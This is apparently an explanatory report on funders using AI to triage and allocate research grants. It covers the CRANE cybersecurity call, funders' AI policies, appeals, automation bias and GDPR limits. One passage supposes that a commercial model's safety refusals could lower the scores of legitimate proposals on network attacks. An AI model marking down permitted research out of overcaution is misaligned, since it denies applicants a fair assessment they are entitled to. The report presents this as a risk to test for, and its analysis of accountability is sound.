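
### When entries are nearly free

A lottery with a short application form tends to attract more entries. Freiraum received 4,918 outlines in its first lottery and 6,033 in its second. Applications to the Volkswagen Foundation rose from 544 in the last round before the lottery to 824 in 2021, although the foundation was also awarding more grants for most of that time. NERC received about 605 applications both before and after its change, probably because it limits how many each university can submit.

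AI could increase the number of applications much further. If a £10,000 grant is worth its full value to an applicant and applying takes £1,000 worth of time, applying makes sense if the chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If AI cuts that time to £100 worth, applying makes sense if the chance is above 1 per cent. With 244 grants, the chance would not fall that low until about 24,000 people had applied. Many people would never apply, but the British Academy has little reason to expect applications to stop at 1,200.

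If reviewers screen entries for quality before the draw, they have to check every extra entry. Holding the draw first limits their workload but can let weak entries crowd out strong ones. Suppose a funder receives 6,000 outlines, of which 1,800 would become strong proposals. It draws 500 and has money for 150 grants. About 150 of the 500 will be strong, so good reviewers could give every grant to a strong project. If AI leads to another 12,000 weak outlines, only about 50 of the 500 will be strong, and about 100 grants will go to weaker projects even if the reviewers choose perfectly.

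Resubmissions increase the number of applications. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* allows people who passed the threshold but lost in the draw to resubmit the same proposal once. If it passes again, their total chance of winning rises from about 32 to 54 per cent with almost no extra work. The Academy now makes them skip a round first, which delays resubmissions but doesn't prevent them. Quotas for universities would limit the number of applications more reliably.

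A funder with too many proposals might want to let an AI decide which ones meet the threshold, then draw lots among those. Applicants would then tailor their proposals to what the AI would pass, because at the British Academy, passing would raise their chance of a grant from zero to about one in three.

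## Who answers for an AI's decision

An applicant rejected by a panel knows roughly who made the decision and can usually read the reviewers' comments. If an AI rejects the proposal before anyone reads it, there may be no one to hold responsible. British cybersecurity researchers had proposals rejected this way in 2026.

### The CRANE call

CRANE is an academic cybersecurity research network led from Oxford. It has £6 million from UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, EPSRC, according to CRANE's *New UKRI-funded network to bolster UK’s cyber security research ecosystem*. In June 2026 it invited members to apply for grants of up to £50,000, from a total of about £580,000, for projects lasting up to nine months.

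CRANE (2026) told applicants in its call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of an award panel would decide the final ranking. In briefing slides the same month, CRANE (2026) said that any use of AI in evaluation would be "subject to institutional limitations".

The AI then rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, Times Higher Education reported on 25 September. After a backlash, CRANE agreed to review every application again, Times Higher Education reported on 5 October. Outcomes had been due by 11 September and projects were meant to start between October and December, so researchers whose proposals had passed the AI also faced a delay.

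Applicants knew that CRANE might use AI, but they had good reason to expect a person to read their proposals as well. The call document said reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria. The rejected half of the proposals had no reviewer who could be held accountable, and the panel did not rank them.

A human check would have taken little work. The longest proposals could be 4,000 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so one person could read 100 of them in about 27 hours. Rejecting half the proposals is also risky, because a weak model can easily put some of the best ones in the bottom half.

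CRANE names its lead and co-leads as accountable for the network, but academics also criticised UKRI, which had supplied the money. UKRI had just signed up to the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, in which British funders say "we do not use generative AI tools to make funding decisions". CRANE had promised only to follow norms "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice", and it is unclear whether UKRI's commitment covers a network that distributes its money. UKRI could settle this by making its AI rules a condition of any grant that the recipient will divide among others.

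The second review could also show how good the triage was. If the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected, CRANE can count how many of the eventual winners the AI had turned down. A triage no better than chance would have rejected about half of them. By early December, CRANE had posted nothing about the triage or the reassessment on its *Calls and Funding* page.

### What funders allow

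The European Research Council's rules for reviewers are among the most detailed. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to delegate the evaluation to AI or to put a proposal into an outside AI system. The ban on delegation applies even if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and no part of the proposal leaks. A reviewer may not use AI to summarise a proposal instead of reading it in full, assess its novelty, write a first draft of the review, or check whether a finished review has missed anything important. Reviewers may use AI to look up the topic and polish their language.

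Other large funders also let applicants do more with AI than reviewers:

- UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* lets applicants use AI to develop hypotheses or write an abstract, but not to produce a whole section without human involvement. Reviewers may use it only to refine their language, and must not speculate about whether an applicant used it.
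- Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare substantive use. Reviewers may use AI for side tasks, such as checking whether someone has already done the research, if they don't enter the application.
- In the United States, NIH (2026) bars reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. It allows applicants limited help, but caps them at six applications a year as principal investigator, partly because of AI-generated applications.
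- Australia's two main research funders, ARC and NHMRC (2026), let applicants use AI as a support tool. Reviewers may improve their wording with it but must rely on their own expertise to score.
- The Research Council of Finland's *Artificial intelligence* doesn't ask applicants to disclose AI use, but forbids staff, reviewers and decision-makers to enter applications into generative AI tools.

One exception is ARPA-H, a US health research agency, which has told applicants that it is piloting AI-assisted review in one programme, according to *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a blog post by the software vendor Granted AI.

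Even the strict rules leave AI some influence. The British joint statement lets funders use secure AI tools to "process" applications, and Wellcome gives checks on eligibility and remit as examples. Deciding whether a project falls within a funder's remit often takes judgement. If staff reject a proposal because an AI tool classified it as out of scope, the tool has helped decide who gets money, even though it wasn't used to assess quality.

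Confidentiality is a good reason to treat applicants and reviewers differently. Applicants can choose to share their own ideas with an AI company, while a reviewer would be sharing someone else's. The ERC also bans reviewers from getting help from a private model, which confidentiality doesn't explain. The ERC argues that understanding and judging the proposal are the reviewer's job.

A drawback of this rule is that ERC reviewers can't ask an AI to list every weakness in a proposal, though applicants can do so before submitting. At Stanford Impact Labs, AI reports included points about borderline proposals that the human reviewers had missed. A funder could keep most of that benefit by having reviewers submit their own scores first, then showing them a secure AI system's list of weaknesses and recording any changes they make.

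A ban on reviewers using AI is also hard to enforce. If reviewers break it in secret, the panel receives an AI's judgement under a person's name. That is worse for accountability than open use, because nobody knows to check the AI's judgement.

UKRI's retrospective trial avoids most of these problems, because the AI's conclusions about old applications can't affect who gets a grant. CRANE instead used its triage on live applications first. But UKRI will be under pressure to move faster. According to Salmon, the science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

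### Two governments and their AI

The US government used AI to cancel grants in April 2025, when it ended more than 1,400 awards from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds history, literature and similar subjects. According to evidence from later lawsuits, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. ChatGPT reportedly answered yes for a museum's plan to replace its heating and cooling system.

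People chose the question that ChatGPT used to label the grants, and people cancelled the awards. In July 2025, early in the litigation, a federal judge in New York blocked the cancellation of some writers' grants, finding that the writers were likely to succeed in arguing that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising their viewpoints. A more accurate model would not have solved that problem, because cancelling only the grants that were in fact related to DEI would still have penalised viewpoints.

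In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's online services website, as a minister who would take over public tenders and make them free of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person still answers for it. There seems to be no public record of Diella awarding a tender by itself.

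Even a fully automated award could be corrupt if officials wrote the requirements to suit one company. Bidders for larger public contracts in the EU have some protection against this, because they can usually get reasons for the decision and challenge it during a waiting period before the contract is signed. Grant applicants rarely have such strong rights.

### Reasons and appeals

Human panels are giving applicants less explanation than they used to, although critics of AI allocators often say that applicants deserve reasons from people. UCSF's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* describes temporary rules under which NIH panels discuss 30 to 35 per cent of applications, down from about 50 per cent. Applicants still get the individual reviewers' critiques, but those whose proposals were discussed get a brief consensus statement and bullet points instead of a narrative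 of the discussion.

Scores may also explain less of the final decision. *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026) describes a policy under which NIH's institutes are to weigh review outcomes alongside agency priorities and budgets, and not rely on score cut-offs. An applicant with excellent reviews could therefore be turned down for a reason that no reviewer mentioned. Applicants to the National Science Foundation may hear from fewer reviewers, because the agency has cut its usual minimum from three external reviewers to two reviewers, one of whom may be internal, according to *NSF changes grant review requirements* (McKenzie, 2026).

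An LLM can easily write a page of reasons for every applicant, but those reasons may not be what produced the score. People also give reasons that weren't the real ones, but a funder can test an AI's. Suppose the stated reason for a proposal's lower score is that the timetable left no time for ethics approval. The funder can add three months for approval to a copy of the proposal and have the AI score each version ten times. If the scores are the same, the timetable probably wasn't the reason.

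Such tests require the funder to keep the exact model, instructions and settings, along with every score and the cut-off. This is easier with a downloadable model than with one that a company may change or withdraw. A funder that relies on a commercial service should at least run its tests while the version it used is still available.

Running the same model again is a poor form of appeal. The new run will probably repeat any mistake the model made about the project, and a changed result near the funding line may just be luck. Suppose single scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A proposal whose long-run average is 0.1 points below the line would have about a one in four chance of passing on a fresh set of ten runs. Applicants would therefore have good reason to appeal whether or not the AI had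 made a mistake.

*Fair or Flawed?* (Sikimić, 2025) recommends letting applicants rebut criticisms and using tools that keep the data on the funder's own systems. For AI triage, the funder could send each applicant the main faults the model found and allow a 300-word reply. A person would then read the criticism, the reply and the relevant part of the proposal. Reviewing 250 rejected proposals at ten minutes each would take about 42 hours. A person should judge the replies because applicants could write them to please the model.

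AI can also help people who want to challenge a human decision. Thelwall and colleagues suggest comparing LLM scores with reviewers' scores to check for bias. Funders could use large gaps to choose which rejections to look at again, though a gap would not prove that the reviewers were wrong.

### When a person only signs off

Many funders promise that a person will make the final decision, but this means little if that person accepts whatever the AI recommends. The topics on which CRANE invited proposals included how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice despite good reasons to doubt it.

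Suppose an AI rejects 250 of 500 proposals and a member of staff has to approve the rejections. At 30 seconds each, this takes about two hours, and the person will probably catch only the most obvious mistakes. Reading each proposal in full, at 16 minutes for 4,000 words, takes about 67 hours. Giving the same 250 proposals three one-hour reviews each would take 750 hours, so a funder can have someone read every rejected proposal and still save about nine-tenths of the reviewing time.

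The share of rejections that people overturn is one sign of whether they are really checking. At la Caixa, it has been between a quarter and two-fifths. A very low share could mean that the AI is accurate or that nobody is reading the proposals. The funder could test this by adding ten strong old proposals to the AI's rejections. A checker who approves the rejection of all ten is not reading them properly.

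Sikimić argues that reviewers should have the power to override an AI's suggestions. They also need some protection when they do. If a reviewer overturns an AI's rejection and the project fails, everyone can see who was responsible, but nobody discovers when a reviewer wrongly accepts a rejection, because the project never happens. Requiring reviewers to give a short written reason whether they accept or overturn a rejection would make it less tempting to agree with the AI.

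### Who sets the standard

Researchers often defend peer review as a form of self-government in which the people who know a field best decide which questions are worth asking. Sikimić opposes full automation partly on these grounds, arguing that scientific knowledge and values change, so experts must keep updating both to judge research. Sikimić also warns that a fully automated system could neglect diversity and exploration.

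This argument has limits when the public is paying. Taxpayers and patients also have an interest in which research gets done, and staff and ministers already set many of the priorities. Experts could keep much of their influence by writing the AI's criteria and checking its results. But they often learn what their criteria should be by arguing about difficult cases. If nobody reads unusual proposals, the criteria may stay the same long after the field has changed, so experts should still read a sample of these proposals every year.

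Using an AI also gives the company that trained it some influence over the results. The company decides how its model handles subjects such as gender, climate policy or Taiwan, and a small change could affect every funder that uses it. Governments can influence those choices too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet the government's standard of ideological neutrality, and described DEI as a dogma that models should not favour. A company that wants federal contracts may adjust its models to comply, and a European funder could end up using those models.

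Safety rules might have a similar effect. Commercial models often refuse to help with hacking or dangerous pathogens, and might mark down a legitimate proposal to study attacks on computer networks. There is no evidence that this affected CRANE's results, but a cybersecurity funder should test for it before using AI.

A funder can test a model with pairs of proposals that use the same method on different subjects, such as a survey of attitudes to climate policy and an otherwise identical survey on pensions. A gap in scores in one pair might reflect a real difference in importance or feasibility. But if proposals on a politically sensitive subject scored lower in 40 of 50 pairs, the funder would have good reason to ask the company for an explanation and to try another model.

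### What the law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Laws that authorise such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

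Giving a person a nominal role in the decision may not be enough to avoid these rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to an AI score that a funder's staff nearly always follow. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data to reach its result, and that giving them a complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement.

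Britain loosened its version of these rules in February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by computer alone if the decisions don't rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a person intervene if asked. A decision counts as automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, so having someone quickly sign off on it would probably not change its legal status.

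It is less clear that losing a grant counts as a significant effect on a person. The money usually goes to a university, and a professor with a permanent job may hardly notice the loss of £10,000. But CRANE let early-career researchers apply for their own salaries. For them, a rejection could mean losing their job, so they would have a stronger case that the effect was significant.

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The list includes recruitment and admission to education, so using AI to award some fellowships and doctoral places might qualify. The list doesn't mention ordinary research grants.

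Public bodies in Britain must also consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, and UKRI cites this duty in its plans for assessment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that a Welsh police force had breached the duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. A public funder that used AI to allocate grants without testing it for bias could face a similar challenge.

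EU bodies such as the ERC must give reasons for their decisions. Rejected applicants can ask for a review of the procedure, but not of the scientific judgement. The ERC's ban on delegation may therefore give them a useful new ground for complaint, if they can prove that a reviewer let an AI judge their proposal.
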